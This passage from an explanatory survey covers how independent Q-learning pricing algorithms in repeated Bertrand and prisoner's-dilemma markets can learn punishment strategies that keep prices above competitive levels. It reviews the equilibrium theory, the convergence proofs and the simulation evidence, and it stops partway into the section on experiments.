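# Learned punishment among independent reinforcement learners: how it arises and how to test for it

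## Repeated pricing games and the algorithms that learn to play them

Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error. The program acts, receives a numerical reward, and gradually chooses more often the actions that have earned high rewards. Economists study competition by giving each firm in a simulated market its own learner, letting the learners set prices against each other for hundreds of thousands of rounds, and observing where prices end up. The learners exchange no messages, and nobody has told them to cooperate. Even so, prices in many of these experiments settle well above the competitive level.

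Researchers disagree about why the prices stay high. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, concluded that the algorithms had learned to punish each other's price cuts, which made cutting unprofitable. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, rebuilt the same market and obtained the same high prices, but concluded that prices stay high because neither algorithm ever tries the price cuts that would be profitable. Frick (2026), in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, used a more modern type of learning algorithm and found that learned punishments made a one-period price cut unprofitable in 36 percent of simulations.

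Consumers pay the same high price whatever the reason the programs set it. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026), which studies language models as price-setters, therefore argues for measuring the price rather than the reasoning behind it. But the reason still affects how worried we should be. If prices are high only because the programs have failed to optimise, firms would probably discard them before they became a matter for antitrust authorities, as Calvano and colleagues point out. Firms would not have that reason to discard programs that keep prices high while playing well, or nearly so.

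### A market with two firms

Most of this argument takes place inside one small model. Two firms sell similar but not identical products. In each period both choose a price at the same moment, and each customer then buys from one firm, from the other, or from neither. Economists call competition of this sort, in which firms set prices and not quantities, Bertrand competition. The share of customers who buy from firm $i$ follows the logit formula

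$$q_i = \frac{e^{(a-p_i)/\mu}}{e^{(a-p_1)/\mu}+e^{(a-p_2)/\mu}+e^{a_0/\mu}}$$

and the firm's profit for the period is

$$\pi_i = (p_i - c)\,q_i .$$

Here $p_i$ is the firm's price, $c$ the cost of making one more unit, $a$ the quality of the products, and $a_0$ the appeal of buying nothing. The parameter $\mu$ measures how different the two products seem to customers. As $\mu$ approaches zero, the products become perfect substitutes and the cheaper firm takes the whole market. When $\mu$ is larger, customers switch gradually as a firm lowers its price.

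Calvano and colleagues set $c=1$, $a=2$, $a_0=0$ and $\mu=0.25$, and much later work has kept these values so that results can be compared. According to *Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude* (2026), this form of demand has become the field's standard benchmark environment.

Two prices serve as reference points. The Nash price is the one at which neither firm gains by changing its own price in a single round. A firm that raises its price earns more on the customers it keeps and loses the ones who leave, and with logit demand the two effects balance when

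$$p - c = \frac{\mu}{1-q}.$$

Both firms satisfy this condition when each charges about 1.473. Each then sells to 47 percent of customers and earns 0.2229 per period.

The monopoly price is the price a single owner of both firms would choose. That owner loses profit when a customer stops buying, but not when a customer switches between the two products, so the condition for the best price becomes $p - c = \mu/(1-2q)$ and the price rises to about 1.925. At that price, each firm sells to 36 percent of customers, 27 percent buy nothing, and profit per firm is 0.3375. Den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel (2022), in *Artificial Collusion*, put this profit 51 percent above the competitive level.

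The "competitive" price here is the Nash price. In the simplest textbook version of Bertrand competition, the products are identical and the firms undercut each other until price equals cost. Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner (2025) explain in *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* that differentiated products give each firm some market power, so the Nash price is above cost. In the baseline market, it is 47 percent above cost. Prices count as supracompetitive only when they exceed the Nash price, so a healthy margin alone is not evidence of supracompetitive pricing.

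### Undercutting once, and undercutting a rival who remembers

Suppose both firms charge 1.925. If one cuts its price to about 1.66, its most profitable response, its share of customers rises from 36 to 62 percent and its profit from 0.3375 to about 0.412. The other firm's profit falls to about 0.200, less than it would earn under ordinary competition. Each firm is tempted to undercut the other and has reason to fear being undercut, so they cannot sustain a price of 1.925 in a one-round game.

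Repetition changes firms' incentives because a firm can make today's price depend on what its rival did yesterday. Under the simplest such rule, permanent reversion to Nash, a firm charges the monopoly price until somebody departs from it, then charges the Nash price forever. Whether this threat deters a firm from departing depends on how much it cares about later profits, which is measured by the discount factor $\delta$, a number between 0 and 1. A profit of 1 next period counts as $\delta$ today, and a profit of 1 in two periods counts as $\delta^2$. *The Economics of Tacit Collusion*, a report for the European Commission by Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues (2003), gives $\delta = 1/(1+R)$ for a firm that faces no risk and can borrow or lend at an interest rate $R$ per period.

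Write $\pi^M$ for the monopoly profit, $\pi^N$ for the Nash profit and $\pi^D$ for the profit from the best undercut. A firm that sticks to the monopoly price earns

$$\pi^M(1+\delta+\delta^2+\dots)=\frac{\pi^M}{1-\delta}.$$

A firm that undercuts collects $\pi^D$ once. From then on its rival charges the Nash price, and the best reply to the Nash price is the Nash price, so the most it can get is

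$$\pi^D+\frac{\delta\,\pi^N}{1-\delta}.$$

Sticking is at least as good as undercutting when the former is no smaller than the latter. Multiplying both by $1-\delta$ and rearranging gives

$$\delta \;\ge\; \frac{\pi^D-\pi^M}{\pi^D-\pi^N}.$$

With the numbers above, the right-hand side is (0.412 − 0.3375) divided by (0.412 − 0.2229), or about 0.39. Calvano and colleagues report a threshold of about 40 percent for the same market. Their baseline experiments use a discount factor of 0.95, well above that threshold. The undercut brings in an extra 0.074 once and costs 0.115 in every later period. At a discount factor of 0.95, the discounted losses total about 2.18, nearly thirty times the gain.

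By comparison, the base case in Ivaldi and colleagues has two firms with identical products and costs. There a tiny price cut captures the entire market and doubles the firm's profit, while a return to competition reduces profit to zero. The threshold discount factor is 1/2 for two firms and $1-1/n$ for $n$ firms, so three firms need a discount factor of at least 2/3. Punishment in the logit market is much milder, since a firm under permanent Nash pricing still earns two thirds of the monopoly profit. The threshold is nevertheless lower in the logit market because the best undercut adds only 22 percent to a period's profit, instead of 100 percent.

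Firms need less patience to sustain a lower collusive price. Keppo and colleagues prove for linear demand that the threshold rises with the price the firms are trying to hold, and the logit market follows the same pattern, with a threshold of roughly 0.24 at a price of 1.775. The threshold also depends on which deviations the model allows. Keppo and colleagues allow each firm only two prices, the collusive one and the Nash one, so a firm can undercut only by dropping all the way to Nash. In the logit market, a firm that did this against a rival at 1.925 would earn about 0.368, compared with the 0.412 it could have earned by choosing a better price, and the threshold would be 0.21 instead of 0.39. A threat that deters a drop to the Nash price may therefore not deter a more profitable deviation, and much of the later dispute is about this problem.

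A discount factor above the threshold makes high prices possible and nothing more. The lecture notes *Infinitely Repeated Games* set out two results that together leave the outcome wide open. Charging the Nash price in every period, whatever has happened before, is an equilibrium for any discount factor below 1. And by a theorem of James Friedman's from 1971, any constant pair of prices that pays both firms more than Nash is also an equilibrium path if the firms are patient enough. Theory therefore permits 1.473, 1.925 and a whole range in between, and, as Ivaldi and colleagues note, it does not predict which of these a given industry will reach. (All of this assumes that the firms know of no final round. If they did, undercutting in that round would carry no penalty, the threat for the round before would lose its force, and the argument would unravel back to the start.)

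The firms in these calculations also know the demand formula and can work out what their rivals' rules imply, whereas the programs in the experiments start without this knowledge.

### Q-learning

The usual program is tabular Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins introduced in 1989. It needs finite lists of situations, called states, and actions. Calvano and colleagues give each firm fifteen equally spaced prices, from 1.428, just below the Nash price, to 1.970, just above the monopoly price. The state is the pair of prices that the two firms charged in the previous period, so there are 15 × 15 = 225 states. Each firm's program keeps its own table with one entry for each price in each state, or 3,375 entries.

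An entry $Q(s,a)$ is the program's current estimate of the total discounted profit it will earn if it charges price $a$ in state $s$ and chooses as well as it can from then on. If the estimates were right, the program would only need to charge the price with the highest entry in the row for the current state, which is called the greedy choice.

At the start the estimates are not right. In the baseline experiments each entry begins at the discounted profit that the price would earn against a rival who picked prices at random for ever. After every period the program corrects a single entry, the one for the state it was in and the price it charged:

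$$Q(s,a)\;\leftarrow\;(1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a)+\alpha\left[\pi+\delta\max_{a'}Q(s',a')\right].$$

The term in square brackets is a fresh estimate, equal to the profit $\pi$ the program just received plus the discounted value of the best entry in the row for the new state, $s'$. The learning rate $\alpha$, also between 0 and 1, sets how far the old entry moves towards the fresh estimate. Calvano and colleagues mostly use 0.15.

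In an invented example, both firms have been charging about 1.78, and one firm's program estimates the total discounted profit from keeping that price at about 6.45 (0.322 per period, divided by $1-0.95$). Its entry for cutting to 1.62 in this state is slightly higher, at 6.50, so it cuts and earns 0.354 this period. Suppose the rival's price also falls in the following periods, and this has happened often enough that the highest entry in the new state's row is only 5.90. The new estimate for cutting is 0.354 + 0.95 × 5.90, or about 5.96, and the entry falls to 0.85 × 6.50 + 0.15 × 5.96, or about 6.42. This is just below 6.45, so the program will keep its price the next time it is in this state.

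The rule does not represent the rival as a decision-maker. Retaliation can affect the program only by lowering the value of the states that follow a price cut. Each program treats the other's prices as part of its environment, which computer scientists call independent learning. The alternative is joint learning, in which each program tries to predict what the others will do using some notion of equilibrium.

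A program that always made the greedy choice would never discover that its low estimates were wrong. So the experimenters make it explore. In period $t$ it ignores the table with probability

$$\varepsilon_t = e^{-\beta t}$$

and charges one of the fifteen prices at random. The parameter $\beta$ controls how quickly exploration dies away. At the value that Calvano and colleagues examine most closely, $4\times10^{-6}$, a program still picks at random about two thirds of the time after 100,000 periods, and a little under 2 percent of the time after a million. Over a whole run, random choice alone visits each entry about twenty times. Twenty corrections at a learning rate of 0.15 leave the arbitrary starting value with a weight of about 4 percent.

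Learning this way is slow. Frick points out that the table does not represent how close one price is to another, so a program that learns something about 1.62 learns nothing about 1.66. Calvano and colleagues accepted the slowness in return for an algorithm with few parameters, each with a clear economic meaning, and with the same basic architecture as programs that have mastered Go and chess. Bichler and colleagues are less convinced by the choice and see little evidence that Q-learning is important or widespread in commercial pricing. The simplicity is useful for studying how punishment could be learned, because one can print out a finished table and read what the program would do in each of the 225 states.

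### Why a learning rival removes the guarantee

Watkins and Peter Dayan proved in 1992 that, under certain conditions, Q-learning by a single learner converges to the best possible policy. The theorem applies to stationary problems, in which the same action in the same state always leads to the same distribution of rewards and next states.

A market with two learners is not stationary. A firm's profit at a price of 1.62 and the state that follows both depend on the other firm's price, which changes as that firm's program explores and revises its own table. An estimate that was accurate after 50,000 periods may therefore be wrong after 200,000, even though the demand formula has not changed. Early in training, the rival sets prices nearly at random. Restraint is pointless against such a rival because, as Frick observes, a firm that prices at random cannot punish anybody. What the programs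 learn in this period favours competitive pricing, and they have to overwrite it later if high prices are to emerge by design.

No general result, then, guarantees that two Q-learners will converge, or that they will play well against each other if they do. Frick gives the same warning about every kind of learner in this setting, including those built on neural networks. The exploration schedule adds a smaller difficulty. Textbook conditions for convergence require the learner to keep trying every action in every state forever, but the exploration rate $e^{-\beta t}$ shrinks so fast that each entry receives only a limited number of random visits. Convergence would therefore not be fully guaranteed even against a rival with a fixed rule.

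Researchers instead check the result after training. Calvano and colleagues treat a run as finished once both programs' greedy prices in all 225 states have stayed the same for 100,000 consecutive periods. Nearly all of their runs met this test. Researchers can then switch off learning and exploration, which leaves a frozen policy, a fixed list of 225 prices with one for each state. Against a frozen rival the problem is stationary, as it never is during training, so a researcher can calculate exactly what the best reply would be and how far the trained program falls short of it.

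### Two scales for one outcome

To say how high prices have gone, researchers place the outcome between the two reference points. Calvano and colleagues do so with profits. Their profit gain is

$$\Delta=\frac{\bar\pi-\pi^N}{\pi^M-\pi^N},$$

where $\bar\pi$ is the average profit per firm once the programs have settled. It equals 0 at the Nash profit and 1 at the monopoly profit. Others do the same with prices, and the price index is

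$$\frac{\bar p-p^N}{p^M-p^N}.$$

*Exploring Competitive and Collusive Behaviors in Algorithmic Pricing with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Deng, Schiffer and Bichler, 2025) reports both measures. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso use only the price version, which they call the collusion index.

The price index and the profit gain are both 0 at the Nash price and 1 at the monopoly price, but they differ at every price in between. If both firms charge 1.775, the price index is (1.775 − 1.473) / (1.925 − 1.473), or about 0.67. Each firm's profit under the demand formula is 0.322, so the profit gain is (0.322 − 0.223) / (0.3375 − 0.223), or about 0.865. The profit gain is higher because profit rises steeply just above the Nash price and is almost flat near the monopoly price.

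| Price at both firms | Profit per firm | Price index | Profit gain | Price above Nash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.473 | 0.223 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| 1.600 | 0.272 | 0.28 | 0.43 | 9% |
| 1.700 | 0.304 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 15% |
| 1.775 | 0.322 | 0.67 | 0.87 | 21% |
| 1.850 | 0.333 | 0.83 | 0.97 | 26% |
| 1.925 | 0.337 | 1 | 1 | 31% |

The last column is there because some papers use neither scale. Keppo and colleagues, for example, describe an average price of 1.775 in this same market as 21 percent above the competitive level. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso's programs reached nearly the same prices as Calvano and colleagues' programs, although the first paper reports an average price index of 0.67 and the second an average profit gain of 0.85. A steady profit gain of 0.85 corresponds to a price of about 1.77 and a price index of about 0.65, so the lower headline figure does not mean weaker collusion.

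The conversion is exact only when both firms hold one common price. Many pairs settle on unequal prices or a repeating cycle, which lowers profit for a given average price. In the extreme case, two programs choose among the fifteen prices at random. Their average price is 1.699, and they score about 0.50 on both scales, based on the profit figures from den Boer and colleagues. Two firms that held a steady price of 1.70 would have a profit gain of 0.71.

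Random pricing scores a profit gain of 0.50 because most of the fifteen permitted prices lie above the Nash price. Den Boer and colleagues object that any early profits in these experiments come from the choice of permitted prices and not from anything the programs have learned. The zero point is also slightly imprecise, because the exact Nash price is not among the fifteen. Two programs that both charged the nearest permitted price above it would already show a profit gain of about 0.12.

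Den Boer and colleagues also question what the profit gain is worth to a firm. It is measured only after the programs have settled, typically hundreds of thousands of periods into a run. With a discount factor of 0.95, profits after the first 165 periods make up less than 0.1 percent of a firm's discounted total, and during those 165 periods the programs set prices almost entirely at random. This is a strong objection to any suggestion that firms with that discount factor would profit from installing untrained Q-learners, but a weaker one to using the profit gain to describe where the programs end up, which is the use that matters for the question of punishment.

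Even as a description, the score does not show whether the programs punish undercutting. Two programs that charged the monopoly price in every state, whatever their rival had just done, would score 1 on either scale, yet they would not respond if a competitor kept undercutting them.

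## How punishment sustains high prices, and how trial and error can arrive at it

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso define punishment as in the theory of repeated games. A punishment strategy responds to departures from a prescribed path of prices and makes them unprofitable. A program that lowers its price after a rival's cut is therefore not necessarily punishing the rival.

A rule can easily meet the first condition and miss the second. Suppose both firms charge 1.925, one cuts its price to 1.66 for a period, and the other responds by charging 1.85 for a period before both return to 1.925. The undercutter gains about 0.074 and then loses about 0.038, so undercutting is still profitable despite the rival's response. Under the definition, a firm that lowers its price after any departure from a path, including a price rise, can still be enforcing that path.

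Several explanations other than punishment can account for high prices or for price movements that resemble punishment. The agents may have failed to learn that undercutting is profitable because neither has tried it often enough. Their learning errors may be correlated, so that both overrate high prices at the same time and keep returning to them. A pair's frozen policies may lead back to the same prices from almost any starting point, so that prices recover mechanically after a disturbance. A firm may also follow a rival's price down because a lower price is now the most profitable one.

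### Threats that a firm would carry out

Two strategies form a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game if neither firm can raise its discounted profit by changing its own strategy. Such an equilibrium can include a threat so costly that the firm making it would never carry it out, because the threat is not tested as long as both firms stay on the equilibrium path. Subgame perfection rules out these threats by requiring the strategies to be best replies to each other from every situation that could arise, including those that follow a departure, so that carrying out the threat is optimal.

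Permanent reversion to the Nash price, the rule behind the 0.39 threshold in the full market, passes this stricter test. If the rival will charge the Nash price forever, a firm can do no better than charge it too. Economists call this rule grim trigger and trace it to *A Non-cooperative Equilibrium for Supergames* (Friedman, 1971). But a single mistake ends the high prices for good, which is a serious problem for programs that make random moves while they learn.

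Dilip Abreu showed in the 1980s that firms can use shorter and harsher penalties, now known as stick-and-carrot strategies. After one firm departs from the high price, both firms charge very low prices for a while (the stick) and then return to the high price (the carrot). If either firm refuses to charge the low prices, the penalty starts again, so even the firm being punished does better by taking part.

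In the logit market, one harsh period of punishment can deter firms too impatient to be deterred by grim trigger's endless mild penalty. Suppose the stick is a single period in which both firms charge a price equal to cost and earn nothing. A firm that undercuts gains 0.074 but loses 0.3375 in the next period, so the threat deters any firm with a discount factor above about 0.22. Carrying out the punishment is also optimal, because a firm that refused could earn at most 0.069 that period and would then face the stick again instead of earning 0.3375. The programs in the standard experiments cannot punish this harshly, because the lowest of their fifteen prices is 1.428. If both charge that price, each still earns about 0.204, only slightly less than the Nash profit, so their punishments must deter mainly by lasting longer.

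### The market with two prices

Fifteen prices allow far too many strategies to list, so den Boer and colleagues restrict firms to two prices, the Nash price of 1.473 and the monopoly price of 1.925. A firm's profit in each period is then one of four numbers.

| | Rival prices high | Rival prices low |
|---|---|---|
| Own price high | 0.3375 | 0.1180 |
| Own price low | 0.3679 | 0.2229 |

A firm earns more by pricing low whatever its rival does, yet both firms earn less when both price low than when both price high. This is a prisoner's dilemma, the standard model of cooperation between self-interested players, in which pricing high is cooperating and pricing low is defecting. A firm that remembers only the two prices from the previous period can face four situations and choose either price in each, so it has sixteen possible strategies, four of which matter here.

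| Last period (own price, rival's price) | Always low | Grim trigger | Tit-for-tat | Win-stay lose-shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High, high | Low | High | High | High |
| High, low | Low | Low | Low | Low |
| Low, high | Low | Low | High | Low |
| Low, low | Low | Low | Low | High |

Tit-for-tat copies the rival's last price. It became famous through Robert Axelrod's work around 1980, and Conjeaud (2026), in *Algorithmic collusion with endogenous exploration*, explains that it does well because it leaves the opponent room to cooperate and answers defection at once. In this market, two firms that both use it are in a Nash equilibrium once the discount factor exceeds about 0.21, but the equilibrium is not subgame perfect. Suppose one firm has just undercut the other. It will charge a high price next, because it copies the price the injured firm just charged. If the injured firm retaliates,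 as tit-for-tat prescribes, the two will take turns undercutting each other forever, each earning an average of about 0.243 per period. If the injured firm forgives, both return to earning 0.3375. At a discount factor of 0.95, retaliating is worth 4.92 and forgiving 6.75, so a firm that is free to optimise will not retaliate.

A firm using win-stay lose-shift, also called Pavlov, keeps its last price after earning either of the two higher profits (0.3375 or 0.3679) and changes it after either of the two lower ones. In other words, it prices high if both firms charged the same price last period and low if they did not. If two firms using this rule are both pricing high and one undercuts, both price low in the next period and return to the high price in the period after that.

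1. The undercutter earns 0.3679 this period, a gain of 0.0304.
2. The prices did not match, so next period both firms price low. Each earns 0.2229, which is 0.1146 less than if nobody had undercut.
3. The prices now match, and both firms return to the high price.

Undercutting is unprofitable when 0.0304 is less than $\delta \times 0.1146$, which means a discount factor above about 0.27. At 0.95, the discounted loss is more than three and a half times the gain. Repeated undercutting does no better, because profit then alternates between 0.3679 and 0.2229 and averages 0.295. If the undercutter returns to the high price a period early, it earns 0.118 and sets off another low-price period, because the prices again fail to match. For the same reason, the firm that was undercut wants to price low along with its rival. The rule is thus subgame perfect, and it is a simple stick-and-carrot scheme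 with a one-period punishment.

As with grim trigger, the threshold would be higher if the firm had a better undercut. If it could choose 1.66, the same one-period penalty would deter it only at discount factors above 0.65, still well below 0.95.

Usui and Ueda (2021), in *Symmetric equilibrium of multi-agent reinforcement learning in repeated prisoner's dilemma*, worked through all sixteen strategies to see which ones two learners could settle on. In their model the players take turns: one finds the best reply to the other's fixed strategy, then the other does the same. They looked for strategies that are best replies to themselves in all four situations. Always low qualifies at any discount factor. Writing $T$ for the profit from undercutting, $R$ for both high and $P$ for both low, grim trigger qualifies when

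$$\delta > \frac{T-R}{T-P}$$

and win-stay lose-shift when

$$\delta > \frac{T-R}{R-P}.$$

With the profits den Boer and colleagues use, these thresholds are 0.21 and 0.27. Tit-for-tat qualifies only if the payoffs and the discount factor satisfy two exact equations, which they do not here. Den Boer and colleagues also checked all 256 pairs of strategies, including those in which the two firms use different strategies, and found no other equilibria.

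If two Q-learners with one period of memory end up with correct tables, they must both be playing always low, grim trigger or win-stay lose-shift. The discount factor determines, before any learning begins, which of these strategies are available. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) therefore warns that, in a game whose threshold is 1/2, a researcher who finds defection at a discount factor of 0.4 and cooperation at 0.6 has measured the threshold and learned nothing about the algorithm.

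### Why punishment has to form late

Early in training, when both agents choose at random, an agent gains nothing from restraint, and its best price is the one with the highest average profit this period. In the two-price market that is the low price, which averages 0.295 against 0.228 for the high one. In the fifteen-price market, the best reply would be about 1.58 in every situation if firms could choose any price. Den Boer and colleagues prove that the best price still doesn't depend on the situation when the rival is only mostly random. For every discount factor, there is a level of exploration above which the only equilibrium is for both firms to charge the same price in all situations, so neither punishes the other.

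As exploration declines, the punishing strategies become equilibria at different times. With two prices and a discount factor of 0.95, grim trigger becomes an equilibrium when the probability of a random choice falls below 0.515, and win-stay lose-shift when it falls below 0.292. Den Boer and colleagues used an exploration rate of $e^{-\beta t}$ with $\beta = 10^{-4}$, which falls to these levels after 6,633 and 12,308 periods. In 1,000 simulated runs, almost no pairs played win-stay lose-shift before period 12,308, and the number that did began to rise afterward.

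### From low prices to high ones: a simplified calculation

Even if an equilibrium exists, the agents still have to find it. Den Boer and colleagues report that before period 12,308, the best strategy for most agents is still to choose the low price whatever the situation. The simplified calculation below shows what could make them abandon that strategy. It ignores exploration, allows two prices, and uses a discount factor of 0.95 and a learning rate of 0.15.

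Each table starts, as in the standard experiments, with the discounted profit that each price would earn against a random rival. That is 0.2278/0.05, or 4.555, for the high price and 0.2954/0.05, or 5.908, for the low price, in all four situations. Both agents have just priced low, and both do so again. Each earns 0.2229 and is back in the same situation, so the only entry that changes is the one for the low price after mutual low pricing:

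$$Q \leftarrow Q + 0.15\,(0.2229 + 0.95\,Q - Q).$$

This entry started too high, because a random rival would have priced high half the time and the actual rival never does. It sinks towards the true value of permanent low pricing, 0.2229/0.05, or 4.458. Each update closes 0.75 percent of the remaining distance. But the entry for the high price has not moved from 4.555, since nobody has tried it. The low price falls below it when

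$$1.450 \times 0.9925^{\,n} < 0.097,$$

which takes about 360 updates. At that point the agent tries the high price. It has learned nothing good about pricing high. The low price has merely disappointed it for long enough.

If both agents switch to the high price in the same period, each earns 0.3375 and they enter a new state, the one that follows mutual high pricing. The table still has its starting values for this state, 5.908 for low and 4.555 for high, so both return to the low price. They then keep alternating between high and low. The value of pricing high after mutual low pricing soon rises, so the agents continue to make that choice. Average profit is 0.280, a profit gain of 0.5, and neither agent has learned to punish.

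To get from this cycle to win-stay lose-shift, the agents must also learn to prefer the high price after mutual high pricing. The entry for the low price in that situation falls as the cycle repeats, but it levels off at about 5.57. The entry for the high price stays at 4.555 because the agents never try it there. Without exploration, they keep choosing the low price after mutual high pricing, and the pair alternates forever.

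If only one agent switches to the high price, it earns 0.118 and its rival earns 0.3679. After one such period, the rival's estimate of the low price's value rises from about 4.56 to 4.77, so it has less reason to follow. The agent that switched keeps trying the high price because its table overestimates the value of the situation that follows. On these numbers, it sets the high price every other period, nearly sixty times in all, before its estimate of that price's value falls far enough for it to settle back on the low price.

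Exploration can complete the move to high prices, but it needs some luck. According to Den Boer and colleagues, an agent comes to favour the high price after mutual high pricing if, in that situation, both agents happen to choose the same price, whether high or low. When only one of them prices high, both agents' tables shift towards favouring the low price. While the agents still prefer the low price, mutual high pricing itself requires both to pick the high price at random in the same period. The chance of this is about 2 percent in period 12,308 and less than 0.01 percent by period 40,000. The two agents' preferences must also switch at about the same time, since an agent that switches much earlier will be undercut until it switches back.

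### What mathematicians have proved

Bertrand, Duque and colleagues (2023) proved in *Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* that Q-learning agents can move all the way from always charging the low price to win-stay lose-shift. As described above, the low price earns less than the agents' estimates, so they begin to alternate between the low and high prices, and then they stop returning to the low price.

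The proof removes both of the obstacles by assumption. Its agents play themselves, sharing one table, so one can never change its preferences before the other. And the starting table must be optimistic in the right places. Without exploration, and with the agents starting from mutual low pricing, the theorem requires three things, stated here with the two-price market's numbers:

- The entry for the high price after mutual low pricing must start above 4.458, so that the agents eventually try it, and below about 5.57.
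- The entry for the high price after mutual high pricing must start above 5.57, so that the alternation ends, and above the starting entry for the low price after mutual low pricing.
- That same entry must start below 6.75, the true value of pricing high forever, so that experience does not disappoint the agents once they get there.

The usual starting table meets the first requirement but not the second, because its value is 4.555 and the minimum is just above 5.57. The theorem therefore does not cover the standard experiments, even in their two-price form.

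Another theorem covers agents that explore at a small constant rate. If the learning rate is also small enough, the agents reach a cooperative strategy with probability as close to 1 as one likes, in a number of periods inversely proportional to the learning rate. This guarantee is weaker than the first theorem's because "cooperative" here includes the alternating strategy as well as win-stay lose-shift. In simulations with 100 runs per setting, Bertrand and colleagues found cooperation most often when exploration and the learning rate were both low, and never at an exploration rate of 0.2. They also replaced the table with a small neural network. Because a researcher cannot set each of a network's starting values by hand, they trained it first against a random opponent and then against itself. The network also moved from always low to win-stay lose-shift, after about 6,000 rounds.

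In *Learning to Charge More*, Chica, Guo and Lerman (2026) replace the shared table with a separate one for each firm, and allow any number of firms and any finite list of prices. The firms experiment until a fixed deadline $T$ and then always make the greedy choice. Every firm charges the same high price forever after the deadline if two conditions hold at that point. First, the high price must have the highest value in each firm's table, both in the situation the firms are then in and in the one that follows when they all charge the high price. Second, no departure from the high price may have a value in any firm's table above the profit from charging the high price forever.

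They then ask how likely firms are to reach these conditions from a table of zeros. Their answer follows a single course of events, in which every firm happens to choose the high price in every period before the deadline. With $m+1$ prices to choose from, and if all firms have done so up to now, each firm does so again with probability at least

$$\frac{e^{v/\tau}}{e^{v/\tau}+m},$$

where $v$ is a value the firm has learned for the high price by then and $\tau$ sets how random its choices are in that period. Multiplying these fractions together, for all firms and all periods before the deadline, gives a lower bound on the probability of lock-in. All prices are equally likely in the first period, and the formula treats the second the same way, so for two firms with fifteen prices the bound can never exceed 1 in 50,625. It proves that lock-in can happen and says little about how often it does.

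More important for punishment, the firms in this proof never undercut, so they never learn that undercutting pays. Chica and colleagues classify the result as a failure to learn. The same argument also works for the competitive price. Chica and colleagues do describe tables that would produce grim trigger, or a strategy in which firms drop to the Nash price after a departure and climb back step by step, but they give no probability that learning arrives at such tables. Their theorem has separate learners but no learned punishment, whereas Bertrand and colleagues' has learned punishment but a shared table.

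Results for other kinds of learner depend heavily on the setting. Agents without memory do not condition on past prices, so they cannot follow any of the punishing rules in the table of strategies. Conjeaud nevertheless proves that if two players each choose how much their memoryless Q-learners explore, both earn more than the one-shot Nash profit in every equilibrium of that choice. An agent that is exploited gradually settles on the uncooperative action, which gives its opponent a reason not to exploit it too much. But Conjeaud also reports a 2024 proof by Dolgopolov that mutual defection is the only stable outcome of the prisoner's dilemma as this kind of exploration vanishes.

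Tit-for-tat reappears when learners have fewer strategies to choose from. *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games* (2026) studies populations of agents that respond only to the opponent's last move and improve by small steps. It proves that agents that almost never forgive a defection all end at tit-for-tat under one condition on the starting population, and all end at always defect under another. Unlike these agents, a Q-learner can also take its own last move into account, and so discover that forgiveness pays better than endless retaliation.

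### What simulated learners do

Researchers were running such experiments long before pricing software became a concern. In *Multiagent reinforcement learning in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Sandholm and Crites (1996) tested a variety of Q-learners against tit-for-tat and against each other. All learned to play optimally against tit-for-tat. They had more trouble with another learner, whose behaviour kept changing, and did best against it with longer memories and longer exploration. In *Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, Vassiliades, Cleanthous and Christodoulou (2011) looked for conditions that would increase cooperation, using simulated spiking neurons as well as conventional learners. These researchers wanted the learners to cooperate, although cooperation between sellers in a market harms customers.

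*A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* (2026) describes a chart of how cooperation between two players varies with their learning rates and discount factors. The chart has one region of high cooperation, one of low cooperation and one of complete defection. *On the Emergence of Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2022) relates the cooperation rates of Q-learners with one period of memory to a mathematical model of how grim trigger spreads through a population.

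Den Boer and colleagues' 1,000 runs are the closest match to the pricing experiments, since they use separate learners with the standard starting table, learning rate and discount factor. Both agents ended with win-stay lose-shift in 41 percent of runs, grim trigger in 2.4 percent and always low in 3.6 percent. The remaining runs, about 53 percent, settled on pairs of strategies that are not equilibria, so at least one agent could have earned more by changing its strategy. Both agents priced high in about 75 percent of periods, much more often than the punishing pairs can account for.

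Den Boer and colleagues take this as evidence against the view that Q-learners systematically learn to collude, and they are right if "systematically" is read strictly. Still, 41 percent is a large share for one pair of strategies out of 256, and nearly nine in ten of the runs that reached any equilibrium reached this one. Trial and error found a working punishment in this small market without the optimistic starting table that Bertrand and colleagues needed, though it also often settled on other strategy pairs with high prices.

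Random moves help explain why win-stay lose-shift is much more common than grim trigger. When two grim-trigger agents are pricing high, one accidental low price sends both to the low price, and they return only if both later pick the high price by accident in the same period. Two win-stay lose-shift agents recover from the same accident after one period in which both price low.

Barfuss and Meylahn (2023), in *Intrinsic fluctuations of reinforcement learning promote cooperation*, tested how much the randomness of learning contributes to cooperation. They used separate agents, random starting tables and Expected SARSA, a close relative of Q-learning that accounts for the agent's own future exploration when valuing the next situation. They then removed the randomness in stages.

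When each agent had perfect information and switched immediately to its best reply, at most 1.6 percent of starting points led to win-stay lose-shift. When the agents moved gradually in the exact direction of average experience, the share rose to between 40 and 50 percent, if the learning rate and the exploration rate were both below about 0.1. When the agents learned from actual, noisy samples, the share rose above 80 percent. In these runs, the numbers of pairs playing grim trigger and always low first grew and then shrank, while the number playing win-stay lose-shift kept growing. Barfuss and Meylahn suggest that noise moves pairs out of the other two equilibria more easily than out of win-stay lose-shift.

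Agents that updated after every round needed on the order of a million rounds to reach high cooperation. Those that averaged over a few thousand rounds before each update needed about a tenth as many, because averaging removed some of the noise but left enough to keep pairs from getting stuck.

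## Experiments that report learned punishment

With fifteen prices, there are too many strategies to list, so the evidence for punishment is less direct than in the two-price market. Researchers look at the prices the agents settle on, force one agent to cut its price and record the other's response, or calculate whether either agent could do better against the other.

### High profits from agents that cannot punish

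Ludo Waltman and Uzay Kaymak published an early experiment of this kind, *Q-Learning Agents in a Cournot Oligopoly Model*, in 2008. In a Cournot market, firms choose how much to produce and the price depends on total output, so a firm that produces less raises the price for everyone. According to Calvano and colleagues, Waltman and Kaymak's Q-learners produced less than in the one-shot Nash equilibrium, and the two researchers called this collusion.

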